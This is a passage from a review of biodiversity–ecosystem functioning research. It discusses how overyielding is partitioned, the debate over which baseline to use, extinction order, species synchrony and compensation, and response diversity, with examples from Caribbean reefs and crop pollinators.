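
The top two rows have the same total, so a researcher who weighed only the whole harvest couldn't tell cooperation or resource sharing from a takeover.

When Loreau and Hector applied the method to BIODEPTH, the selection effect averaged about zero. It was positive in Ireland and at Sheffield and negative in Portugal. Complementarity was positive overall and tended to be higher in plots with legumes, but it rose with the number of species even after the analysis accounted for legumes. The sampling objection applies more to the early years at Cedar Creek. In *From selection to complementarity*, Fargione, Tilman and colleagues (2007) found that the main cause of the extra biomass there shifted from sampling to complementarity between 1996 and 2005.

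*The analysis of biodiversity experiments*, by Hector, Bell and colleagues, notes that "complementarity" covers species using different resources, species helping one another, and mixtures suffering less from pests and diseases. The method cannot separate these effects. *Partitioning changes in ecosystem productivity by effects of species interactions*, a 2025 paper that proposes a different method, argues that neither component measures the effect of any particular interaction.

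The division also assumes that species share complementarity equally. Suppose A yields 350 grams in the mixture and B yields 100, its expected share. A has gained 150 grams without reducing B's yield, but the formula counts 37.5 grams of that gain as selection. In 2005 the ecologist Jeremy Fox published a three-way version that separates gains like this one from gains that come from reducing other species' yields.

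Maier (2023), in *Chasing Biodiversity Off the Scientific and Conservation Tracks*, objects more broadly that the equation cannot be evidence that diversity causes anything, because it only rewrites the definition of the gain in equivalent algebra. Maier is right about the algebra, and causal evidence has to come from the random assignment of species numbers to plots. But the yields in the equation are measured, so BIODEPTH could have produced a large selection effect and no complementarity. It didn't, which counts against the claim that the gain there came from productive species taking over.

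### Mixtures against the best monoculture

A simpler test is whether a mixture yields more than its most productive species does when grown alone, which ecologists call transgressive overyielding. If that species simply took over the mixture, the mixture would yield no more than the species does alone.

Most mixtures produce more biomass than the average monoculture but not more than the best one. *Impacts of plant diversity on biomass production increase through time*, a 2007 analysis of 44 experiments, found that mixtures produced on average 1.7 times as much biomass as monocultures. They beat the average monoculture in 79% of experiments but the best one in only 12%. With more data, Cardinale, Matulich and colleagues (2011) reached the same conclusion with high confidence in *The functional role of producer diversity in ecosystems*. The most diverse mixture beat the best monoculture in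 138 of 375 comparisons (37%) and on average yielded about 13% less.

Ecologists had often wrongly taken such failures as evidence for selection effects. In the top row of the table, the mixture only equals A alone, although both species do better than expected. In the 44 experiments, complementarity accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Newer data from grasslands and forests show the same pattern. According to *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands*, complementarity was generally positive and made up the larger share, while selection was positive in some experiments and negative in others. However, Cardinale and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to say how much of the complementarity comes from species dividing up resources.

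Comparing a mixture with the best monoculture is also biased against the mixture, because researchers pick the best monoculture after seeing the harvest. Suppose 16 species all have a true yield of 100 grams per plot, and chance variation between plots has a standard deviation of about 20 grams. If each species is grown in one plot, the highest yield will be about 135 grams on average. A mixture's true yield would have to be about 35% higher than that of any of its species to match this. Replicate plots reduce the bias but don't remove it.

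In the 2007 analysis, mixtures also became more likely to outyield their best species the longer an experiment ran. By the seventh year at Cedar Creek, Tilman and colleagues found many species-rich plots that did so. For a farmer who knows the land well and plans to resow every couple of years, the best single species is still usually the safer choice for yield.

### A dispute over the baseline

In *Not even wrong* (2018, published in *Ecology* in 2019), Pillai and Gouhier attack both the comparison with monocultures and the formula. They argue that the comparison is partly circular. Competing species can usually coexist for long only if each limits its own growth more than it limits the others'. Such species will generally produce more together than the average of their monocultures. An experimenter who starts with species known to coexist should therefore expect a gain, and learns little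 from finding one.

Pillai and Gouhier propose to predict each mixture's yield from plots that hold only two species. Let α be the reduction in one species' yield for each gram of the other. In BIODEPTH, α averaged about 0.35. If every species yields 100 grams alone and every α is 0.35, a pair yields 148 grams and sixteen species yield 256. Suppose the sixteen actually yield 200 grams. Loreau and Hector's method attributes a gain of 100 grams to diversity, whereas Pillai and Gouhier's attributes a loss of 56. In simulations based on the BIODEPTH values, Pillai and Gouhier found positive effects by the usual measure and negative ones by their own.

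In a comment under the same title, Loreau and Hector (2019) replied that this answers a different question from theirs, which was whether a species-rich community functions differently from a species-poor one. A monoculture is the natural starting point for that question. They argued that because biodiversity consists of coexisting species, removing every effect of coexistence would remove the thing under study. They also denied that the gain was obvious in advance. In the 1990s ecologists still took seriously several theories in which species persist without dividing up resources, and the dispute with Huston was about whether selection alone could explain the results.

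Pillai and Gouhier (2019) answered that they had never called all effects of coexistence trivial. They compare the expected gain to marbles in a jar, since nobody would run an experiment to find out that more marbles displace more volume. They do not dispute that the usual baseline measures a real change, but they question the change's scientific value. A real change is enough for anyone who manages land, because a rancher whose pasture falls from sixteen species to one loses the 100 grams however predictable the loss was. Pillai and Gouhier's baseline is more useful to a theorist who wants to know whether many species together do something that pairs do not.

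Pillai and Gouhier also object that the partition assumes half as many plants of a species will produce half the yield. Plants with fewer neighbours grow larger, so a monoculture thinned by half may still yield 80% of the original. They conclude that ecologists shouldn't use the method without first checking that every species' yield rises in proportion to its abundance.

Loreau and Hector point out that most experiments keep the total number of plants constant. If A and B are interchangeable, replacing half of A's plants with B's leaves the remaining A plants just as crowded, so they yield half as much as the full stand, as the method assumes, and no false gain appears. For species that differ, Loreau and Hector accept that strong nonlinearity would make their estimates inaccurate, but they cite three newer methods that allow for it and still find significant effects of diversity. The exact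 split between complementarity and selection is therefore less reliable than the gain itself, which is one measured harvest minus the average of others.

### Which objections apply to stability

The argument over complementarity and selection is only about average yield. Neither term includes year-to-year variation, and an ecologist can calculate a plot's coefficient of variation without monoculture baselines or assuming linear relationships. The argument therefore bears on claims about stability only through overyielding.

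The Cedar Creek figures give a rough limit on how much the sampling effect could contribute this way. Suppose a single productive species takes over each 16-species plot and yields 2.8 times as much as the average monoculture. If variance rises as the mean to the power 1.60, as measured there, the standard deviation of the plot's yield is 2.8^0.8, or 2.28, times as large. Its temporal stability is then 2.8/2.28, or about 1.23, times that of the average monoculture. Such a takeover would therefore raise stability by about 23%, roughly a third of the observed 70% gain.

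A sampling effect could also apply to stability itself. Sixteen randomly chosen species are more likely than one to include an unusually stable species, and if that species takes over, the plot will be stable too. Loreau and Hector's partition cannot detect this effect, because it ranks species by yield. A direct test would compare each mixture with its most stable species grown alone. The 70% gain is relative to the average monoculture, so it doesn't rule out this effect.

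The problem of hidden treatments applies fully to experiments on stability. Fertiliser can change how much a plot's growth varies as easily as how much the plot grows, and random assignment is the only general protection against such effects.

A mixture's failure to outyield the best monoculture matters less for stability than for productivity. Suppose the best species yields 100 grams on average with a CV of 40%, and a mixture yields 87 grams with a CV of 24%. In a year when both are 1.5 standard deviations below their averages, the monoculture yields 40 grams and the mixture 56. Productive species may be steadier than average, which would narrow this difference, but a mixture with a lower average can still yield more in a bad year. Bradley Cardinale and others reported in 2013 that diversity enhances both production and stability but that the sizes of the two effects are independent. If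 so, doubts about extra yield give little reason to doubt the gain in stability. Their finding also fits poorly with Tilman's view that extra biomass was the main source of stability at Cedar Creek.

### When species disappear in a particular order

Choosing species at random protects an experiment from hidden treatments, but it imitates extinction poorly, because ploughing, overgrazing and warming remove some kinds of species long before others.

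Hector, Bell and colleagues describe a method, based on the Price equation from evolutionary biology, that shows why the order in which species are lost matters. Suppose four species contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10 grams to a total of 100, and two of them disappear. The average species contributes 25 grams, so losing two at random would remove 50 grams on average. Losing the two largest contributors removes 70 grams, of which 50 is due to the number of species lost and 20 to which ones they were. Losing the two smallest removes only 30 grams. The method also counts a third part of the loss, the change in the surviving species. If the remaining plants grow by 15 grams in the space left to them, the loss shrinks by 15 grams.

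Seabed animals show how this can make real losses worse. In *Extinction and Ecosystem Function in the Marine Benthos*, Downing, Solan and colleagues (2004) used a survey of 139 invertebrate species in Galway Bay, Ireland, to model how extinctions would affect the mixing of sediment by burrowing animals, on which much other life in the water depends. Mixing generally declined as species disappeared, but the size of the decline depended on whether the species at greatest risk also mixed the most sediment. One of the researchers explained in a University of Washington account of the work that large species often go extinct first and also move the most sediment.

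Larsen, Williams and Kremen (2005), in *Extinction order and altered community structure rapidly disrupt ecosystem functioning*, found the same combination in field studies of bees pollinating crops in California and dung beetles on recently created islands in Venezuela. In both groups, large species tended to be the most efficient and the most likely to disappear where habitat was lost. In their simulations, function declined more than it would have under random extinctions. The number of insects also fell along with the number of species, so some of the decline came from having fewer animals rather than fewer species.

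Zavaleta and Hulvey (2004), in *Realistic species losses disproportionately reduce grassland resistance to biological invaders*, found that losing rare species from Californian grassland communities did far more harm than randomised experiments had suggested. They worked out a realistic order of loss from the differences between existing communities and built experimental communities to match. Whole functional groups disappeared sooner than they would have by chance, and resistance to an invading plant fell steeply. Rare species usually contribute little biomass, but they can still be among the last plants that use a particular resource.

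When species disappear, the survivors can compensate for some of the loss. Thomsen, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences of biodiversity loss diverge from expectation due to post-extinction compensatory responses*, modelled seabed communities in which the remaining species became more numerous after others had gone. As a result, the effects of extinction differed from what the losses alone would suggest. Such compensation can be slow, though, as the kangaroo rat removal described earlier showed.

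None of these studies measured how steady a function was from year to year. The insurance hypothesis suggests that the order in which species are lost should affect steadiness too, because a single pressure tends to leave similar species behind. Suppose sixteen species have an average correlation of 0.1 and half of them disappear. If the correlation among the survivors stays at 0.1, the total's CV rises by 17%, by the formula for equally variable species. If the survivors are more alike, with a correlation of 0.3, it rises by 57%. Species that survive repeated droughts may also be individually steadier, which would offset some of the rise in a dry year but not when a new disease arrives.

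### Do experimental plots resemble real meadows?

Random assembly can also produce communities that would never occur naturally. Jochum and colleagues (2020), in *The results of biodiversity–ecosystem functioning experiments are realistic*, tested how much this distorts the results. They compared plots from the Jena and Cedar Creek experiments with real grassland by number of species, plant traits and evolutionary relatedness. The experiments covered nearly the whole range of real communities and included some with no real counterpart.

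They then discarded the unrealistic plots and repeated the analyses. For 10 of 12 relationships between diversity and ecosystem functioning, the effect did not differ significantly from the one in the full data. This is good evidence that strange combinations of plants don't drive the results. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a plot that resembles a real meadow now may not resemble that meadow after grazing doubles. The realistic plots were also weeded, so the test doesn't show what happens when other species can move in.

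Studies of unsown vegetation have produced conflicting results. An experiment in the Patagonian steppe, *Higher effect of plant species diversity on productivity in natural than artificial ecosystems*, found that diversity had a larger effect on productivity in natural ecosystems than in artificial ones. Pooled data from mature natural grasslands show clear effects of competition but no detectable increase in production from small-scale diversity. Those grasslands differ in soil, grazing and past disturbance, any of which could hide or outweigh a modest effect.

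## Long-term field records: do species compensate for one another?

Some ecologists have counted the species in the same lakes, reefs and meadows for decades without choosing which species live there or weeding out newcomers. Their records can show whether some species increase when others decline, a pattern called compensatory dynamics.

### Two measures of moving together

The variance ratio, the older of the two main measures, is the variance of the community total divided by the sum of the species' variances. If species fluctuate independently, their covariances are zero and the ratio is 1. Compensation pushes it below 1, and shared good and bad years push it above 1. Gonzalez and Loreau point out that the ratio can also be 1 because positive and negative covariances cancel, for example if two grasses rise and fall together while one herb rises as another falls.

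Loreau and de Mazancourt instead use the same 0-to-1 synchrony index as Thibaut and Connolly. It divides the variance of the total by the squared sum of the species' standard deviations, which is the variance the total would have if all the species were perfectly correlated.

In the invented two-species plot from the first section, each species had a variance of 200, and so did their total. The variance ratio is therefore 200/(200 + 200), or 0.5. Each species has a standard deviation of about 14.1, and the square of their sum is 800, so the synchrony index is 200/800, or 0.25.

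For k equally variable species with an average correlation of r, the variance ratio is 1 + (k−1)r, and the synchrony index is that ratio divided by k. As explained earlier, r cannot fall below −1/(k−1).

| Number of species | Lowest possible average correlation | Variance ratio if r is 0.1 | Synchrony index if r is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 16 | −0.07 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
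| 100 | −0.01 | 10.9 | 0.11 |

Negative covariance is a poor test of compensation in a species-rich community, because even perfect compensation would produce only a slightly negative average correlation (the limit in the second column). The variance ratio magnifies such small correlations, but it is also noisy. If sixteen equally variable species fluctuate independently and each year is independent of the last, the ratio from ten years of data will fall between about 0.3 and 2 in 95% of cases. Compensation would have to remove more than two thirds of the total's variance before a ten-year record could show it clearly.

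The last two columns move in opposite directions. With a constant correlation of 0.1, the variance ratio climbs far above 1 as species are added, even though pooling removes more and more of the variation. A ratio above 1 means only that the total is less steady than it would be if the species were independent. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* found a positive average correlation in about 84% of the communities it examined, but in more than half of these, small differences between the populations' fluctuations still did a lot to steady total abundance.

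### Most species rise and fall together

The best-known search for compensation is Houlahan and colleagues' *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities* (2007). They reasoned that if competition drives year-to-year changes, a species should decline when its competitors increase, so species should covary negatively on average. In 41 natural communities of various kinds, species tended to covary positively. They concluded that yearly fluctuations depend more on conditions such as temperature and rainfall than on competition.

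According to Gonzalez and Loreau, the covariances were positive in 31 of the 41 data sets. They object that Houlahan and colleagues did not test whether any of these values differed from chance. This criticism is fair for claims about a single community, but it hardly affects the overall tendency. If positive and negative covariances were equally likely and the data sets were independent, 31 or more would be positive only about once in a thousand tries.

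They also complain that the data from Portal, the site of the kangaroo rat removal, left out the small mammals, which are among the best examples of competitors compensating for one another. But adding one more data set would not change the count much. Their most important objection is that a positive covariance does not rule out competition. If the weather makes the whole community grow and shrink, the species' abundances can rise and fall together even while the species compete for shares of the total.

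### How rain can hide compensation

To illustrate this with the two-species plot, suppose rainfall now adds 20 grams to each species in years 1 and 4 and removes 20 grams from each in years 2 and 5, with everything else unchanged.

| | Effect of rain on each species | Species A | Species B | Community total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +20 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Year 2 | −20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 120 |
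| Year 4 | +20 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Year 5 | −20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Variance | 320 | 520 | 520 | 1,480 |

The correlation between the species has risen from −0.5 to +0.42, the variance ratio from 0.5 to 1.42, and the synchrony index from 0.25 to 0.71. An ecologist with only this record would conclude that the species do not compensate for one another, although they still do so exactly as before once the effect of rain is removed.

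The hidden compensation still stabilizes the total slightly. Without it, the variance would be 1,680 and the CV 41%, compared with 38% in the table. When there was no rain effect, the same compensation lowered the CV from 20% to 14%. Positive covariances therefore suggest that shared conditions outweigh compensation, but they don't show that compensation is absent. Houlahan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about yearly fluctuations.

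Their result is also less of a problem for the insurance hypothesis than it first appears. They looked for signs of competition, but in the theory, differing responses to the environment steady the total whether or not species compete. Loreau and de Mazancourt have suggested comparing the species' growth rates per individual instead of their abundances, since covariation in growth rates is easier to predict from theory.

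### Months, years and decades

Species' abundances can rise and fall together on one timescale but offset each other on another. Vasseur, Gaedke and McCann (2005), in *A seasonal alternation of coherent and compensatory dynamics occurs in phytoplankton*, studied the algae of Lake Constance in central Europe, some of which are more edible to grazing animals than others. In winter and spring, when grazing is light and competition for nutrients is relaxed, the more and less edible algae rise and fall together. In summer and autumn, when grazers and a shortage of nutrients both limit growth, one kind tends to increase as the other declines, a seasonal change that sampling once a year would miss.

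Gonzalez and Loreau describe an experiment in which researchers gave pond communities regular pulses of nutrients. The animal plankton species rose and fell together over 10 to 20 days, which matched the timing of the pulses, but compensated for one another over about 60 days. In ponds with a constant nutrient supply, the species moved together at the 60-day scale, with a variance ratio of about 2.

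If such cases were common, yearly counts could be hiding a great deal of compensation. Vasseur, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Synchronous dynamics of zooplankton competitors prevail in temperate lake ecosystems*, looked for it in records of small crustaceans from 58 sites in 54 lakes, mostly in North America. The records covered 17 years on average, with about 27 species per site. The analysis had three steps:

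1. Wavelet analysis split each species' record into fast and slow fluctuations, on timescales from about a month to a decade, and estimated how strong each was at each date.
2. For every site, date and timescale, the researchers divided the size of the whole community's fluctuation by the size it would have had if all species had moved in step.
3. They compared this ratio with 1,000 simulated versions in which they shifted the timing of each species' fluctuations at random. They called the community synchronous if its ratio was above the simulated median, and compensatory otherwise.

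The communities were synchronous in 85.8% of the combinations of site, date and timescale, compared with about half expected if species were independent. Synchrony was strongest at the scale of one year, as expected where winter affects every species. Compensation was not more common across the lakes than expected by chance at any combination of date and timescale.

This is evidence against the idea that compensation is widespread but hidden by yearly sampling. It does not rule the idea out, because intense competition may last for only a small part of each year, and most of the lakes were sampled too rarely to catch it. Some of the larger crustaceans also eat the smaller ones, so the records do not cover only competitors. The term "synchronous" also covers a wide range, and towards the lower end the variance of the total was less than a quarter of what perfect synchrony would have produced.

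*Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community* recommends looking at longer timescales, above about five years if the seasons are the main influence, and comparing groups of species that live differently rather than close relatives. A 24-year record from grassland in Inner Mongolia, which Gonzalez and Loreau cite, fits the second recommendation. As rainfall between January and July varied, grasses that spread by underground stems, tufted grasses and broad-leaved herbs compensated for one another.

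### Whether to remove the trend

Over decades, whether species appear to compensate for one another can depend on whether ecologists first subtract each species' long-term trend. After about 1984, the crustaceans in the lakes around Sudbury, Ontario, became more synchronous on timescales longer than a year. Vasseur and colleagues think this may reflect recovery from acid pollution, with acid-tolerant and acid-sensitive species both slowly becoming more abundant. Ecologists can learn little from such a shared recovery about how the species respond to good and bad years, which is a reason to subtract it.

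In other records, species compensate for one another through their long-term trends. Gonzalez and Loreau describe two skate fisheries in the northeast Atlantic where two species disappeared and three large ones declined considerably. Smaller skates increased, perhaps because they had eaten much the same food as the larger ones, and the combined catch stayed steady. Subtracting each species' trend from the data would remove this replacement. A steady total can also hide the loss of species, which matters for conservation.

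Slow fluctuations can also produce false evidence of compensation in statistical tests. To find out what chance would produce, researchers often shuffle the years of each species' record separately and recalculate the variance ratio many times. But a population that is large this year will usually still be large next year, and shuffling destroys this carry-over. Two populations that drift slowly and independently can easily move in opposite directions for a decade by chance. Shuffled records rarely do this, so this chance pattern looks like compensation. When Solow and Duplisea used a method that keeps the carry-over, the apparent compensation in a set of fisheries data was no longer significant.

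### Does synchrony matter more than the number of species?

Synchrony may affect how steady the total is even if true compensation is rare. Valencia, de Bello and colleagues analysed records from thousands of vegetation plots around the world in *Synchrony matters more than species richness in plant community stability* (2020). They found that synchrony predicted a plot's stability better than the number of species did. Land management, added nutrients and climate treatments had fairly weak and varying effects on stability.

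This comparison favors synchrony because it is one of the two factors in Thibaut and Connolly's formula for the total's CV, whereas the number of species can affect stability only by changing one of those factors. If extra species steady a total by making the community less synchronous, a model that includes both species number and synchrony will tend to attribute the effect to synchrony. The result still shows that plots with the same number of species differ a lot in how closely those species fluctuate together, which a land manager would miss by only counting species.

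*Functional traits mediate the effect of land use*, a 2025 study of plants and arthropods in grassland and forest, separates direct effects on stability from indirect ones. Synchrony and the variability of the dominant species directly affected stability more often than other factors, including the number of species. When indirect effects were included, more species generally meant more stability, especially for grassland plants and forest arthropods.

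Asynchrony also matters more for stability in some kinds of organism than in others. *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long-Term Studies* (Viblanc and Muller-Landau, 2025) summarises an analysis of 21 to 40 years of records from many sites in Finland. For birds, butterflies, moths and algae, asynchrony explained more of the difference in stability between sites than the steadiness of single populations did, but for small and large mammals it explained less.

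Sasaki, Tachibana and colleagues (2026), in *Herbivore species asynchrony underpins multitrophic stability across plants, herbivores and predators*, followed a whole food chain in 128 plots of Inner Mongolian grassland. A group's total was generally steadier when its species fluctuated asynchronously. Asynchrony among the plant-eating insects and other arthropods was also strongly associated with average stability across plants, herbivores and predators. But the data consist of only three yearly counts, which give very rough estimates of synchrony and stability.

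### Nine years of meadows and pastures

*Climate variability reduces biomass stability in species-rich grasslands, depending on management* measures how much different processes contribute to stability. In 2014 researchers in central Germany sowed meadows and pastures with the same 56 native species. They mowed the meadows, let sheep graze the pastures, and sorted samples of the spring and summer growth by species for nine years. Statistical averaging accounted for about 64% of the stabilisation, asynchrony for about 24%, and steady dominant species for the remaining 12 or 13%.

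The method behind the 24% attributes some stabilisation to asynchrony even when no species makes up for another's losses, so the figure does not measure compensation. On its asynchrony scale, 1 means no stabilisation, and species that fluctuate independently score about 0.71. The method that Zhao and colleagues applied to American grasslands would attribute all the benefit of independence to averaging. Either way, most of the stability in these fields came from having many species that did not fluctuate perfectly in sync.

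The researchers also divided the nine years into overlapping three-year periods. In periods when the shortage of water varied more, averaging and asynchrony both steadied the total less. Dominant species steadied it more, but not enough to offset this. Four of the nine summers were extremely dry, and the researchers think the droughts were severe enough to affect the species similarly and reduce diversity. Under the insurance hypothesis, protection should fail in this way. But there were only seven overlapping periods, all from one site, so most of the evidence comes from a few bad summers.

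### When nitrogen changes everything at once

A field record in which richer communities are less synchronous and more stable does not by itself show that diversity caused the difference, because some other influence may have changed richness, synchrony and stability. Viblanc and Muller-Landau describe an example from the Great Barrier Reef, where Tsai and Connolly analysed 39 fish communities over 27 years. Communities with more species were less synchronous and had steadier totals. But the reefs with fewer species were closer to the coast, where they were more exposed to nutrients and other disturbance from human activity. Tsai and Connolly concluded that environmental differences ultimately explained the pattern.

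A grassland experiment by Davidson and colleagues, which Viblanc and Muller-Landau also summarise, shows the same problem in a case where researchers controlled the outside influence, by adding nitrogen to plots that they followed for 22 years. In the last decade or so, plots with more nitrogen had fewer species, less even mixtures of species and less stable growth. More synchronous plots were also less stable. In the statistical model that best fitted these years, neither the number of species nor their evenness affected synchrony or stability. An ecologist who did not know about the nitrogen might still have blamed the instability on the loss of species. The results for the first seven years were different, so a short experiment would have been misleading.

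Huston raised the same objection to the Cedar Creek drought study, in which fertiliser had created most of the differences in richness. The nitrogen experiment provides some evidence for the objection, but it doesn't prove that losing species was harmless. Nitrogen and low richness occurred together in these plots too, so a modest effect of richness would be hard to detect separately from the effect of nitrogen. The researchers also randomised neither richness nor synchrony.

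## Spare species and species that respond differently

Nitrogen, drought and disease can each harm many species at once. Whether a community keeps functioning then depends partly on functional redundancy, meaning that several species do the same job, such as fixing nitrogen or grazing seaweed. In 1992 the ecologist Brian Walker proposed that conservationists sort species by what they do in an ecosystem and give priority to groups with little redundancy. By this reasoning, a group with many species looks safe because it has spares.

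Spare species help only if they survive whatever removed the others. Elmqvist, Folke, Walker and colleagues (2003), in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, therefore gave a separate name, response diversity, to the variety of reactions to environmental change among species that contribute to the same function. The insurance hypothesis also relies on species responding differently, and response diversity applies that idea to species that do the same job.

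Suppose the species in a group do the same job, each produces an equal share of 100 units of output, and none grows to make up for another's losses. In a heatwave, a sensitive species loses 80% of its output. If two species differ in tolerance, one loses 80% and the other loses nothing. If five species differ, they lose 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and nothing. A disease can also wipe out one species.

| Group | Output after a heatwave | Output after the disease | Output after both, if the disease kills the most heat-tolerant species |
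|---|---|---|---|
| Two species, equally sensitive to heat | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Five species, equally sensitive to heat | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| Two species, different tolerances | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Five species, different tolerances | 60 | 80 | 40 |

In the heatwave, five equally sensitive species do no better than two. The extra species help only against the disease, which harms just one of them. A group is better protected against heat if its species differ in tolerance, but a group of two loses that protection when its tolerant member dies. The number of species that can do a job therefore doesn't measure protection against a threat they share, and the same is true of the number of language models that can do a task.

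### Grazers on Caribbean reefs

Seaweed competes with corals for space, so coral reefs depend on animals that eat it. On Caribbean reefs, these were mainly parrotfish, surgeonfish and a long-spined sea urchin, *Diadema antillarum*. Around Jamaica and many other islands, people caught most of the large fish. The urchins, which had lost both competitors and predators, kept the seaweed short.

Fish and urchins both grazed seaweed on Caribbean reefs but responded differently to fishing. This response diversity protected the reefs at first, because urchins kept grazing as fishing reduced the number of fish. But grazing then depended almost entirely on one urchin species, and a diver who looked only at the seaweed would not have noticed. In 1983–84 a disease killed well over 90% of the urchins across most of the Caribbean. The disease did not affect fish, but too few fish remained to take over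 the grazing.

The marine ecologist Terence Hughes reported in 1994 that coral cover in Jamaica had fallen from more than 50% in the late 1970s to less than 5%, while seaweed had spread over more than 90% of the reef. Hurricanes had broken much of the coral, and without the urchins to graze it, seaweed occupied the space where new corals could have settled.

Even a reef with many kinds of fish may lack a spare species for a particular role. In *Rare Species Support Vulnerable Functions in High-Diversity Ecosystems* (2013), Mouillot, Bellwood and colleagues compared the traits of 846 reef fishes, 2,979 alpine plants and 662 tropical trees. The species with the most unusual combinations of traits were mostly rare. Among the fish whose roles had the least backup from similar, common species, 98% were regionally rare. The batfish *Platax pinnatus*, for example, has little backup. It can help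 a reef recover after seaweed has taken over, which many common seaweed-eating fish could not do. However, Mouillot and colleagues inferred most of these roles from traits, and a species with unusual traits does not always have an unusual role.

### Wild bees on farms

Many species of wild bee can pollinate the same crop, so pollination is a convenient test of whether response diversity steadies a service in practice. In 2009 Rachael Winfree and Claire Kremen looked for stabilising mechanisms in two data sets on wild bees and crops. In both, bee species responded differently to the same environmental conditions. Some also responded to a condition close to the farm, and others to the same condition over a wider area. They found no sign that some species became more common where others became scarce. The study did not show how much response diversity steadied pollination.

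Later studies tested that link, with mixed results. *Response diversity to land use occurs* (2013) reports that bee species in all three crops studied responded differently to the amount of farmland in the landscape, but that this did not generally stabilise pollination.

One possible reason is that species contribute unequally. Suppose one bee species makes 90 of every 100 visits to a crop and another makes 10. If farmland halves the first species' population and doubles the second's, the two species respond in opposite directions, but total visits still fall to 65.

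Response diversity can instead come from a single common species that does well under pressure. *Dominant species stabilize pollination services through response diversity, but not cross-scale redundancy* (2024) reports that response diversity was associated with steadier pollination on 16 blueberry farms in New Jersey, but that one bee species, *Andrena bradleyi*, caused the effect. This bee specialises in blueberry and was abundant at farms surrounded by intensive blueberry growing, where other bees were not. Farmers there depend on one species, much as the Caribbean reefs depended on one urchin.

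Stavert, Pattemore and colleagues found in *Exotic species enhance response diversity to land-use change but modify functional composition* (2017) that most pollinators that benefited from more intensive farming were introduced species. These introduced species partly stabilized the total number of pollinators, but rarely the number within each functional group. The total can therefore stay the same even when insects that do a particular job are lost.

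These land-use studies mostly compared places, and a service that varies little between farms may still vary a lot between years. Studies of changes over time are more encouraging. *Bee Species Diversity Enhances Productivity and Stability in a Perennial Crop* (Rogers, Tarpy and Burrack, 2014) found evidence that bees' different responses to weather steadied visits to blueberry flowers. *Wild insect diversity increases inter-annual stability in global crop pollinator communities*, a 2021 analysis of crops around the world, found that more diverse pollinator communities varied less from year to year.

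A one-day count can also make species look more interchangeable than they are. Rutgers' *Bee It Known* describes a study of dozens of American farms where different bees were the main pollinators at different times of the season and in different years, so many that looked like spares on one date were needed on another. Meeting a pollination target over a whole season took two to three times as many species as meeting it on one date, and meeting it over six years took twice as many as in a single year.

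### Measuring differences in response

Ecologists can estimate response diversity from species' traits. They distinguish effect traits, which determine what a species does in the ecosystem, from response traits, such as the highest temperature it can tolerate. Laliberte, Wells and colleagues (2010), in *Land-use intensification reduces functional redundancy and response diversity in plant communities*, used both kinds in a meta-analysis of 18 gradients of land-use intensity with more than 2,800 plant species. They grouped species with similar effect traits, then measured redundancy by the number of species in each group and response diversity by how widely response traits varied within it. On average, groups had fewer species and less varied response traits where land use was more intensive, although the results differed considerably between gradients.

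This method requires ecologists to know which traits matter for which purpose, and many traits matter for both. Deep roots, for example, affect both how much a plant grows and how it copes with drought. The method also assumes that traits predict how a species will respond to a real disturbance.

The alternative is to measure how each species' abundance or growth changes along an environmental gradient, such as temperature, and compare the resulting performance curves. Ross, Petchey and colleagues (2023), in *How to measure response diversity*, recommend two measures based on such curves. Dissimilarity is how much the responses differ in size or direction, and divergence is how far losses and gains balance. For a single disturbance, Kunze, Petchey and colleagues (2026), in *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*, calculate divergence as

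[(max − min) − | |max| − |min| |] / (max − min),

where max and min are the highest and lowest responses among the species. If three species change by −40%, −10% and +20%, the range is 60 and the two extremes differ in size by 20, so divergence is 40/60, or 0.67. It is 1 if the largest gain equals the largest loss, and 0 if no species gains.

Divergence can miss useful differences. In the heatwave example, the groups with different tolerances have a divergence of 0 because no species gains from the heat. Yet they keep three times as much output as the equally sensitive groups. The formula also ignores abundance, so a community can get a perfect score when one rare plant gains 40% and every common plant loses 40%.

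A species' performance curve also depends on which other species are around it when ecologists measure it. Cold may slightly harm a plant growing alone, but in a meadow the same plant may spread because the cold harms its competitors more. A curve measured in the meadow includes that benefit, which could disappear among different neighbours.

Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) tested the insurance hypothesis in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*. From 150 German grassland plots, they worked out how the abundance of 96 plant species changed with the intensity of mowing, grazing and fertilising. As land use intensified, 47 species became more common, 39 became rarer and 10 showed no consistent trend.

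The researchers then moved turf from 39 of the plots to a botanical garden and cut each piece into four. They mowed the pieces once or twice a year, with or without fertiliser, so land use became more intensive for some and less intensive for others. After two years, pieces that had started with higher response diversity had changed less in greenness, a rough indicator of plant growth. They had also lost more species without replacement, whereas pieces with low response diversity tended to gain new species to replace the ones they lost.

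Plants that tolerate a change can keep a meadow productive while others disappear. But response diversity fell where land use had intensified, so the same meadow may be less protected if land use changes back. Pitzer and colleagues compared greenness on only two dates, late June 2020 and mid-August 2022, so their result concerns one lasting change rather than year-to-year stability.

### Response to what?

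A meadow's response diversity depends on the disturbance, because its plants may differ widely in their tolerance of drought but hardly at all in their tolerance of mowing. Ross, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-led priorities for a response diversity research agenda in ecology*, surveyed 69 researchers in the field, and 55% said that response diversity had no widely accepted definition. The ten who thought it had one disagreed about what the definition was. Of the 25 who suggested how to clarify the concept, four used the phrase "response to what?"

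Naming one disturbance may not be enough either. Polazzo, Limberger and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Response Diversity of Ecological Communities Experiencing Multifarious Environmental Change*, point out that earlier measures covered only one environmental variable, while real communities face several at once. Walker, Crépin and colleagues, in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*, want planners to build response diversity deliberately into food production, public health and transport. Planners would have to decide which threats to prepare for, and they cannot measure responses to a threat nobody has thought of.

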